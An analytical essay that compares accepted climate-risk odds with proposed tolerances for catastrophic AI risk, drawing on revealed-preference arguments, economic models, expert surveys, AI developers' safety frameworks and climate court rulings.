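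Dividing each estimate of existential risk by the chance of passing 4°C gives the implied chance of existential catastrophe if warming passes 4°C. The table assumes that existential catastrophe happens only above 4°C.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe | Share of 4°C worlds that end in it, if 4°C has a 1% chance | If 4°C has a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 |
| Halstead, 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

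Ord's figure, though it looks small, implies a fairly grim view of 4°C of warming, unless much of the risk he estimates comes from warming after 2100 or from crises at lower temperatures. The two estimates also differ by a factor of a hundred, much more than the climate models differ from one another.

None of these sources gives a probability of losing a quarter of humanity, so the next table uses invented chances of catastrophe at each level of warming. The odds of reaching each level, about 29 percent for 3 to 4°C and 4 percent for more than 4°C, come from Climate Action Tracker.

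| Catastrophe if warming is 3–4°C | Catastrophe if warming is above 4°C | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.7% |

The total varies almost fortyfold between rows, even though every row uses the same odds for each temperature. Between 40 and 55 percent of the total comes from warming of 3 to 4°C, because warming in that range is about seven times as likely as warming above 4°C. A government that focused only on preventing 4°C could therefore miss about half of the danger.

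The odds of different temperatures limit how high the chance of catastrophe can plausibly be. If warming below 3°C would not cause a catastrophe, the chance of one this century could reach 10 percent only if about three in ten of the scenarios that pass 3°C led to the loss of a quarter of the world's people. Published damage estimates fall far short of that, although they mostly leave out the wars and famines that would make such losses possible.

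## The view that society has accepted these odds, and what that would permit for AI

Governments have known for decades that their emissions carry a risk of disaster. They set up the IPCC in 1988, and since 2013 its summaries, which government delegates approve line by line, have given carbon budgets with odds attached. Yet annual CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 percent higher than in 1990. One way to read this record is that governments weighed the odds against the benefits of cheap energy and carried on, and that society has therefore accepted those odds.

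The benefits were large. Since 1990, average life expectancy has risen from about 64 to 73 years, and billions of people have gained electricity, mostly from fossil fuels. Governments also knew fairly well what better odds would cost. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that pathways with a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C would make the world economy 1.3 to 2.7 percent smaller in 2050 than otherwise, before counting the damage avoided. The economy would still at least double from 2020. Governments have not adopted the policies needed to follow such a path. Britain's official advisers even put a number on the risk of disaster, setting a 1 percent limit on the chance of 4°C of warming.

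Governments promised much more than this in the Paris Agreement when they pledged to stay "well below 2 °C". But such a pledge is easy to sign, and people who hold this view think the amount of fossil fuel governments burn is better evidence of what they accept.

The argument that society has accepted the odds is stronger for missing 2°C than for catastrophe. Governments have had estimates of the odds of missing 2°C since 2013. But few researchers have published odds of passing 4°C under current policies, and hardly anyone has estimated the chance of losing a large part of humanity, so if governments accepted those risks, they did so without knowing how large they were.

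### Starr's revealed-preference argument

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic case for inferring which risks society tolerates from the risks people already run. Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, wanted to know how safe a new technology had to be. He assumed that decades of trial and error had brought society to a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies, so he could find that balance in accident statistics.

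Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough dollar value of the benefit per person, for activities such as driving, flying, hunting, smoking and using electricity. People seemed to tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from activities imposed on them, such as power generation. The tolerated risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

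Climate change and AI both endanger people who did not choose the risk, so both fall on the stricter side of Starr's 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. But under his cube rule, if AI were worth ten times as much to the average person as fossil fuels, it would be allowed 1,000 times the risk. Starr fitted that rule to a handful of activities that kill people one or a few at a time, so it is no guide to catastrophes, which are far outside his data.

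Starr later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people a year. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), he considered this equal to the ordinary risks of life that people accept. Applied to 8.2 billion people, the limit would allow 820,000 deaths a year, more than the highest World Health Organization projection of climate deaths around 2050. By this standard, the deaths researchers expect from climate change would be tolerable.

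The same limit would also allow a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that everyone dies, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Over a century, that adds up to a 1 percent chance of extinction. Under a limit on individual risk, 820,000 scattered deaths and a small chance of human extinction count as equally bad. Starr himself distinguished between the two, and the difference is why some regulators set separate, much stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

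His main assumption is also open to doubt, since people may live with a risk and still think it too high. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey in which 76 people in Oregon rated thirty activities and technologies and wanted many of them to be less risky. People's conduct also shows only the minimum risk they will tolerate, since someone who lives with a danger of 1 in 1,000 might also have lived with 1 in 100. So even if governments have accepted the climate odds, we cannot infer the highest risk they would accept.

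According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risks. They argue that AI companies have gone well past this and are themselves deciding how much risk is tolerable.

### The economic case for accepting some warming

Economists also have an argument for accepting some warming that doesn't depend on what governments have done. In DICE, Nordhaus's model, a planner cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne of CO2 would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. Cutting further would make people poorer overall. Warming on this "optimal" path has consistently exceeded 2°C. It reached about 3.5°C in 2100 in the 2016 version and about 2.6°C in DICE-2023, which Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024.

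Much of that drop comes from a higher estimate of damage. DICE-2023 assumes that 3°C of warming costs 3.1 percent of world output, about one and a half times the 2016 version's figure, partly to allow for tipping points. It also assumes that all countries cut emissions wherever this is cheapest, and it discounts the future at roughly 4 to 5 percent a year. At 4.5 percent, $100 of damage 75 years from now counts as less than $4 today. At 2 percent it counts as about $23, and the optimal policy would cut emissions much faster. Such choices strongly affect the results. When Martin Hänsel, Moritz Drupp and colleagues updated the 2016 version's climate science, damages and discounting in 2020, the optimal path stayed at or below 2°C under many experts' views on discounting.

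Barrage and Nordhaus don't consider current policies optimal, although their 2.6°C optimum is close to the warming that UNEP and Climate Action Tracker expect from those policies. Their model, DICE, projects well over 3°C on current policies, and they recommend a higher carbon price than most countries have. Even on their optimal path, the chance of passing 4°C would be about 3 percent, three times Britain's limit, if the uncertainty is as wide as Climate Action Tracker's. DICE calculates the path from central estimates and makes only a small allowance for disaster, so its optimum is not a considered judgement that a 3 percent chance of passing 4°C is worth accepting.

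The same reasoning can produce a tolerance for AI directly, without any reference to the climate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must choose between a world without transformative AI and a gamble. With some probability AI causes extinction at once, and otherwise the economy grows much faster. The planner should take the gamble only if

chance of extinction < 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI, if it goes well)

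Here is an illustration. Suppose that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, that a year of life is now worth six times a year's spending, and that the planner discounts future wellbeing at 2 percent a year. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the future is worth 350 units without AI and 550 with it, so the planner breaks even at 1 − 350/550, or 36 percent. If extra money matters less to people who are already rich, the answer changes a great deal:

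| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Highest extinction risk worth taking (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 36% |
| Half as much | 5% |
| A quarter as much | 2% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that the tolerable risk is much lower for a more risk-averse planner and higher when AI brings faster growth. All three figures are high by the standards of any safety regulator. They assume a planner who gives little weight to people living centuries from now, and who would trade everyone's life for growth whenever the calculated benefit exceeded the loss. The figures don't show whether actual people would agree with this planner.

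### From climate odds to an AI tolerance

Nobody seems to have published the argument that the climate odds set the tolerance for AI risk, so the version here is a reconstruction. Writers who compare the two risks tend to draw a different lesson. Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in AI, argues in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that governments have built an enormous response to climate change and almost nothing for AI. He calls the neglect "a moral choice we are making collectively, by inaction". He treats inaction as a choice, much as Starr did, but wants people to reconsider it.

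The reconstructed argument has two steps. By continuing to emit, society has shown that it accepts a certain probability of a certain harm. It should therefore accept the same probability of an equally bad harm from AI, at least if AI's benefits are as large. Everything then depends on which of the climate odds one starts from:

| Climate odds | Harm | Period | Probability | Rough annual rate (author's arithmetic) | What it would permit for AI |
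|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the limit | Passing 2°C by any amount | 75 years | 33% | 1 in 190 | A one-in-three chance of missing a safety target, with or without deaths |
| Extreme warming on current policies | Passing 4°C | 75 years | 1–4% | 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 1,800 | A 1–4% chance of severe global harm, perhaps with tens of millions of deaths |
| Britain's criterion | Passing 4°C | 92 years, from 2008 | Under 1% | 1 in 9,000 | A chance below 1% of the same harm |
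| Ord's estimate | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | A 1-in-1,000 chance per century of extinction or permanent collapse |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 330 and the annual rates by a factor of more than 500. Someone who says that society "accepts climate risk" could mean any of these numbers, but only Ord's 0.1 percent is for existential harm. An estimate of how much risk of human extinction from AI the climate precedent allows therefore has to start from that figure.

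Even Ord's figure has problems as a measure of the risk society tolerates. He was estimating how dangerous climate change is, and no government has endorsed his number or any other for existential risk. If Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, the precedent would allow 100 times less risk from AI, so a lower estimate of climate risk would make the standard for AI stricter. This odd result follows from treating whatever risk society faces as the risk it has accepted.

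The annual rates also depend on the assumption that the danger is spread evenly over the period. If most of the danger from AI comes in five years and society is willing to accept the whole 0.1 percent risk in those years, the permitted annual rate rises to 1 in 5,000. A regulator who instead held each year to 1 in 100,000 would allow a total risk of only 0.005 percent over the same five years.

### How estimates of AI risk compare

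Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how bad the harm from AI could be by 2030 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated the ones they knew about. They did this in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw each other's answers and reasons between rounds.

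For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths or an "existential threat to humanity", financial losses of at least $100 billion, or intangible harms such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this for two futures. In the "business as usual" future, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

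| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, and all of them still had at least a 5 percent chance with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance over five years as intolerable.

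There are good reasons to think these numbers are too high. Experts rated only their own fields, where they may be especially worried, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk are probably more concerned than those who don't. The percentages are averages, which a worried minority can pull up, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the catastrophic level in particular. The percentages also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several risks.

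The survey also counts much milder harm than the headlines suggest. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", but a $100 billion loss meets the survey's threshold even if nobody dies. Hurricane Harvey alone did about $125 billion of damage in 2017, although climate change was responsible for only part of it. The World Health Organization's lower projection is that climate change will be causing a million extra deaths every four years by mid-century.

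On this scale, climate change is almost certain to be catastrophic. Anyone who infers society's tolerance for risk from its conduct would have to conclude that society accepts a near-certain catastrophe of this size, and the experts' 21.5 percent for AI would be well within that tolerance. This result is better evidence of a flaw in the method than of how much AI risk society would accept, because a million deaths spread over years of heatwaves and malaria may provoke a very different reaction from a million deaths in one attack.

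Estimates of existential harm allow a closer comparison with the 0.1 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 respondents who got this version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version to their audience, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, which shows how much estimates depend on who is asked.

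In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debated such estimates for months. By the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Chatonsky reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. Ord, in the same book as his climate estimate, put the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at 1 in 10.

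| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability | Rough annual rate (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tournament's AI experts | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 1 in 950 |
| Hinton | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 1 in 280 to 1 in 130 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | 5% | Unknown |

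All the annual rates exceed 1 in 100,000, the tolerance that follows from Ord's climate estimate. Even the superforecasters' figure is about five times that tolerance, and Ord's figure for AI is about 100 times it. Ord's two estimates give the cleanest comparison because he used the same definition and period for both. If the climate precedent permits only as much existential risk as society already runs from climate change, AI development is well over the limit on any of these estimates.

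Starting from 33 percent, which is only the chance of missing a temperature limit, leads to the opposite conclusion. That tolerance, equivalent to 1 in 190 a year, would cover everything in the table except the upper end of Hinton's range. Britain's 1 percent falls in between and would cover only the superforecasters' estimate. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is could disagree about whether the climate precedent permits it, because they started from different climate odds.

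These estimates are judgements about something that has never happened, and those of the superforecasters and the AI experts still differed by a factor of almost eight after months of debate. The superforecasters also made theirs in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. But the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of five at the low end, and several hundred at the high end, for the risk from AI to fall within the 1-in-100,000 tolerance.

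### How AI developers state their tolerance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Campos and colleagues give an example of what a full answer would look like: "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. (They chose the figure only as an illustration. Kept up for five years, it would allow a 41 percent chance.)

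No company appears to have given such a number for catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found none that stated the highest probability of severe harm the company would accept. Some do define severe harm. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind said it had no acceptance criteria for the risk of models pursuing their own goals because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. Companies often revise these frameworks, so a later version may include a probability.

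Developers offer a capability threshold instead of a probability. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, for example, is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the industry still usually sets limits this way. They object that capability leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as how many people are trying to cause it.

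Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups a year try to use a model to build a weapon, safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and one in 100 of those who get through succeeds. The chance of an attack is then about 1 percent a year. If 1,000 groups try, it rises to almost 10 percent, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed and the company has followed its framework. Nobody can calculate the risk tolerance that a framework implies without figures like these. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve developers had little or no commitment to tracking such outside changes.

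Some frameworks also measured a company's risk against its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Countries can make much the same argument about their share of global emissions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each developer judges its models against those already on the market, the total risk can keep rising while every new model looks acceptable. The risk could end up far higher than any company would have agreed to at the start.

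## The view that the odds were never accepted

No government chose a 1 to 4 percent chance of passing 4°C. That chance results from the energy policies of nearly 200 countries, whose governments mostly had jobs, prices and the next election in mind. Critics of the revealed-preference argument deny that emissions show what risk anyone tolerates, because a group can end up running a risk that every member thinks is too high.

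### How a group can run a risk that none of its members want

A country that burns coal keeps all the electricity but shares the warming with everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 identical countries each own a stock of fossil fuel that would earn its owner $50 billion. Each country that burns its stock raises the chance of a climate disaster by 0.04 percentage points, so the chance is 4 percent if they all do. The disaster would cost every country $10 trillion.

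Burning the fuel adds 0.04 percent of $10 trillion, or $4 billion, to a country's own expected losses. Since the fuel earns $50 billion, the country is better off burning it whatever the others do.

| What the countries do | Chance of disaster | Expected result for a country that burns | Expected result for a country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody burns | 0% | – | $0 |
| Only one burns | 0.04% | +$46 billion | −$4 billion |
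| All but one burn | 3.96% | −$346 billion | −$396 billion |
| Everyone burns | 4% | −$350 billion | – |

They all burn, and each ends up $350 billion worse off than if nobody had. None of them would accept more than a 0.5 percent chance of disaster for $50 billion, because 0.5 percent of $10 trillion is $50 billion. An observer can't infer from their conduct that they tolerate the total chance of 4 percent, or even set a lower bound on the risk they will tolerate, because none of them could choose the total.

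The example depends on every country being small. A country the size of 30 of them would earn $1.5 trillion by burning its fuel but add $3.6 trillion to its own expected losses, so it would stop even if nobody else did. China emits about 30 percent of the world's CO2, and the G20 countries produce three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Daily Sabah. The largest emitters therefore can't entirely blame the others, and their conduct probably reveals something about their priorities. They may expect most of the harm to fall on other countries or on later generations. That would show that they are willing to impose a risk, but not that the people exposed to it have accepted it.

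### The small island states' objection

Some of the most exposed countries rejected the risk openly. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a group of 39 countries (Al-Monitor, 2026), was already campaigning for a 1.5°C limit when most governments were talking about 2°C. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, Tuvalu and several other countries refused to endorse the accord containing the 2°C limit. Because UN climate conferences decide by consensus, the conference could only "take note" of the accord. Six years later the island states got 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, but governments agreed only to pursue efforts towards it.

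Several of them had also declared, when they joined the UN climate convention in the 1990s, that joining did not mean giving up their rights under the law of state responsibility, the rules on when a state must answer for harm it causes. The International Court of Justice later cited such declarations as evidence that the climate treaties had not replaced those rules.

The islands get little of the benefit in return for the risk. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme* says the Pacific small island states produce about 0.03 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

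In September 2026, UNEP concluded that warming would pass 1.5°C. *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026) quotes UNEP's finding that for low-lying island nations "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Another 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise, which UNEP expects by 2050, would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. IPS (2026) reports that salt water also gets into drinking water and farmland. People may therefore have to leave an island long before the sea covers it, and cooling the planet later would not undo all the damage.

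UNEP added that exceeding 1.5°C "should not be interpreted as safe or acceptable". AOSIS responded in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) that the world was playing "a dangerous game of roulette" with the future of island communities and that the limit still stood.

The weight of this objection depends on whose acceptance matters. The members of AOSIS have about 65 million people, less than 1 percent of the world's population, so if a society's tolerance is whatever most people will accept, their refusal hardly changes it. But safety regulators usually also limit the risk to each individual, so that benefits to the majority cannot justify unlimited danger to a few. The chance that people on low-lying atolls will lose their homes, their land and possibly their country is far above the British nuclear regulators' limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, although that limit applies to the risk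 of death, which is a different harm from losing a home.

The islands object to harm that is likely at 1.5 or 2°C. Their objection is weaker evidence about whether people would accept a small chance of a global catastrophe, which few governments have discussed in those terms.

### What the European Court of Human Rights held

An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, a group at particular risk in heatwaves, took Switzerland to court for doing too little about climate change. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the association's favour in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). By 16 votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, as JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports. They held that this right entitles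 people to have the state protect them effectively from serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and quality of life. They also found unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court.

Switzerland had missed its target of cutting emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2020. From 2013 to 2020, its emissions averaged about 11 percent below that level. After voters rejected a stronger law in 2021, Parliament passed a stopgap law that ran to 2024, which left no legal targets for 2025 to 2030. The government had also never calculated a national carbon budget. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must set a date for carbon neutrality, quantify the emissions they will allow until then through a budget or an equivalent method, set interim targets, and act in good time.

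The Swiss government pointed out that one country has little influence on the global climate. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share, and that failing to take reasonable measures is enough to make a state responsible if those measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. On this reasoning, the collective-action problem does not excuse a state's continued emissions, even though it explains them.

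The Court also limited how far voters can accept the risk on everyone's behalf. It held that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the law, and noted that future generations will bear a growing burden but have no part in today's decisions. Germany's constitutional court had raised a similar concern about people's freedom after 2030. States therefore have wide discretion over how to cut emissions but less over how much protection to aim for.

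Even so, the judges did not choose any odds. The association had estimated that Switzerland could emit another 440 million tonnes of CO2 from 2020 for a 67 percent chance of meeting the 1.5°C limit, or 330 million for an 83 percent chance. Under the planned cuts, the larger budget would run out around 2034 and the smaller one around 2030. The Court cited both estimates without saying which budget Switzerland had to meet. It found a violation largely because Switzerland had not set an emissions budget.

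In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament responded to the judgment by declaring that the country was already doing enough. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, disagreed and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

People also have little chance of using the European Convention on Human Rights against other countries' emissions, which cause most of the climate danger to people in any one country. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a case that young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other states (Council of Europe, *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*). It found that the other 32 did not have jurisdiction over the applicants.

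### What the International Court of Justice said

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which advises the UN on international law, issued an opinion on the duties of all states. All 15 judges agreed on the opinion, which is not legally binding. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, it began with a campaign by 27 students that Vanuatu and other island states took to the UN.

The International Court of Justice concluded that 1.5°C is now the "primary temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement, although the treaty's text appears to make 2°C the main limit and 1.5°C an extra effort. Governments resolved at later conferences to pursue 1.5°C, and the court treated those decisions as an agreement about what the treaty means. Each country's climate plan must reflect its highest possible ambition, and all the plans together must be capable of achieving the goal.

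Separately from the treaties, every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty also binds states outside the Paris Agreement, so the United States still has it after leaving. A state breaches the duty if it fails to take all the measures within its power, not just because warming passes 1.5°C. The judges did not decide whether any particular country had breached the duty.

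The judges did not attach a probability to the goal either. A plan "capable of" limiting warming to 1.5°C might have a two-thirds chance of doing so, an even chance or less. The judges also noted that 1.5°C itself is not considered safe, as IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* points out, so meeting the goal would not prove that the remaining risk was acceptable.

These rulings weaken the claim that society has accepted the current path, because governments signed the treaties that the judges applied. If they had knowingly accepted 2.8°C of warming, it would be odd for them to agree to a duty to try to prevent it. But the same governments included no penalties in the Paris Agreement for missing its goals, so they may be less committed to those goals than the text suggests.

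### What people say they want and what they will pay for

In 2024, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published the largest study of public willingness to pay. They used a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, conducted in 2021 and 2022. Of those surveyed, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine percent said their government should do more.

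One percent of income is a substantial contribution, though somewhat less than what the IPCC estimates a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C would cost the world economy in 2050. The respondents also underestimated one another's willingness to contribute, guessing on average that only 43 percent of people in their country would. People have less reason to contribute if they expect others not to, so this mistake could help keep emissions high even where most people want them cut.

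But survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In the United States, just under half of respondents said they would give 1 percent of their income, which for a typical household is more than $60 a month. In a 2023 poll by the University of Chicago's energy institute and AP-NORC, only 38 percent of Americans were willing to pay a carbon fee of $1 a month.

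Voters have also turned down real measures many times. Washington State voters rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and again in 2018. The French government cancelled a fuel-tax increase in 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. In 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised the cost of petrol and air travel. Two years later, 59 percent of them approved a law that set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 but left most of the measures to be decided later. The Swiss government had told the European Court of Human Rights that the 2021 vote was against the proposed means and not against fighting climate change. Both votes fit that account, but they also fit the view that people support climate action until they learn what it will cost them.

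Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement in his first term, voters re-elected him, and the country left again in January 2026. UNEP estimates that the exit and the policies that came with it will add about 0.1°C of warming, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, a far larger increase than any other country's, Daily Sabah reports. Trump has called climate change a hoax. Voters who agree with him deny the risk, so they have not weighed and accepted it, but many others who voted for him presumably believed the scientists and cared more about something else.

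All this makes it hard to argue that most people find the climate risk intolerable. If someone calls a danger unacceptable but won't pay a dollar a month to reduce it, their refusal to pay is better evidence of their view than what they say.

The votes are also imperfect evidence, because a voter deciding on a national carbon tax is in the same position as a country in the example above, paying the full cost of a cut whose benefits go mostly to others. A voter can therefore reject the tax and still want everyone to cut emissions together. To test this, Adrien Fabre and colleagues asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a worldwide cap on carbon emissions, with the revenue shared equally among everyone on Earth. In the study, published in 2025, 76 percent of the Europeans and 54 percent of the Americans supported the plan even after being told that the typical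 person in their country would lose money.

This is also only a survey, and a real scheme would face opponents and campaign advertising. But it suggests that people are reluctant to pay at least partly because they don't want to pay alone. In 2024, 62 percent of Washington State voters chose to keep an existing carbon market, although it had probably raised petrol prices. Overall, the public seems to want less climate risk than it has, but how much less is unclear.

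### What this view implies for AI

If nobody accepted the climate odds, those odds can't justify running the same risk with AI. At most, they show what societies fail to prevent. They are still useful as a warning, because when each developer or country gains from moving ahead and shares the danger with everyone else, the total risk could reach several percent without anyone having judged it worthwhile. But predicting that the world may run a 4 percent risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't justify permitting that risk.

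This view also does not provide a stricter number. The island states named a temperature, the judges described duties, and the survey respondents asked for more action, but none stated a probability of disaster they would accept. The 0.5 percent in the example could be calculated only because the example's costs and benefits were invented. To find a comparable figure for AI, a government would have to ask people how much risk they would accept and what they would give up to reduce it, preferably on the assumption that other countries would do the same.

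## The view that the odds record a badly managed risk

Even if governments did accept the climate odds, they may have chosen badly, and a bad choice about climate change would be a poor model for handling AI risk. Many professional risk managers think governments approached climate change in the wrong order, by asking what is most likely to happen before deciding what they most need to prevent.

### Working back from the outcome to avoid

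A risk manager starts with the outcome to avoid, decides how small its probability has to be, and works out how to keep it that small. King, Schrag and colleagues applied the first part of this method to the climate in *Climate Change*, a 2015 study commissioned by the British Foreign Office.

For heat, they start from conditions that could kill a person resting in the shade. In hot regions such as northern India, the yearly chance that an exposed person meets such conditions becomes significant at about 5°C of global warming and could pass 50 percent at about 7°C. They then ask when the world might get that hot. On the highest emissions path then in use, warming of 7°C is very improbable by 2100 but becomes more likely than not during the following century. (The current path is well below that one.)

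The last step runs from a permitted probability to a target. Suppose that a government wants to avoid 4°C of warming by 2100, and that the uncertainty is as wide as Climate Action Tracker's:

| Permitted chance of passing 4°C | Median warming to aim for (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3°C |
| 0.5% | 2.2°C |
| 0.1% | 2.0°C |

Current policies lead to median warming of about 2.6 or 2.7°C, so they fail even the loosest of these tests, the one Britain's Committee on Climate Change adopted. But keeping to the 67 percent budget for 2°C would result in median warming of about 1.9°C and would pass all three. The same plan can have a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C and a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 4°C. The charge of bad management therefore applies much more to current policies than to the two-thirds convention.

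The method relies most on knowledge of the worst outcomes, which scientists have studied least. King and colleagues cite a count of the temperatures mentioned in the IPCC's 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary mentions 2°C and 4°C many times, 5°C once and nothing higher.

Scientific caution may be part of the reason. Jay Gulledge, who contributed to the study, explains that scientists try hard to avoid false claims, so they usually set a result aside if it had more than a 5 percent chance of arising by luck. Risk managers worry more about overlooking a real danger. Trevor Maynard of the insurance market Lloyd's of London adds that insurers call a high estimate of losses "conservative", while scientists use the word for a low one.

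Sutton (2019), in *Climate Science Needs to Take Risk Assessment Much More Seriously*, blames a widespread belief among climate scientists that their job is to predict what is likely and that assessing risk is someone else's job. According to the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's summary, *Why climate science needs to learn from risk assessment*, he thinks this belief is wrong because unlikely but severe events carry the highest risks. The IPCC gave such events more attention in 2021, but its carbon budgets still covered only odds between 17 and 83 percent.

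None of this determines what probability a government should permit. In a foreword to the 2015 study, the British minister Baroness Anelay asked of the effects of climate change, "What probability of their occurrence can we tolerate?" King and colleagues regard the answer as a value judgement and leave it to their readers.

### The insurers' 1-in-200 test

One possible benchmark comes from insurance. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin within the next year at or below 1 in 200 (0.5 percent). Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, suggest that governments could decide how far to cut emissions in the same way, by setting an acceptable risk of the worst case. They conclude that the world is running a higher risk with the climate than insurers run with their own solvency.

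A 33 percent chance of missing 2°C looks reckless next to 0.5 percent because the first figure covers the rest of the century and the second covers only one year. An insurer that took the maximum permitted risk every year for 75 years would have a 31 percent chance of ruin at some point. By that measure, the two-thirds carbon budget is about as risky as the insurers' rule.

Missing 2°C by a tenth of a degree is also nothing like ruin. Whether the world runs more risk than an insurer depends on the temperature at which ruin is supposed to begin:

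| If ruin means passing | Chance by 2100, current policies | Same risk spread evenly over 75 years | Compared with the insurers' 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 85–90% | 1 in 40 to 1 in 33 a year | 5 to 6 times higher |
| 3°C | 24–33% | 1 in 270 to 1 in 190 a year | About the same |
| 4°C | 1–4% | 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 1,800 a year | About 10 to 40 times lower |

(The yearly rates are the author's arithmetic.)

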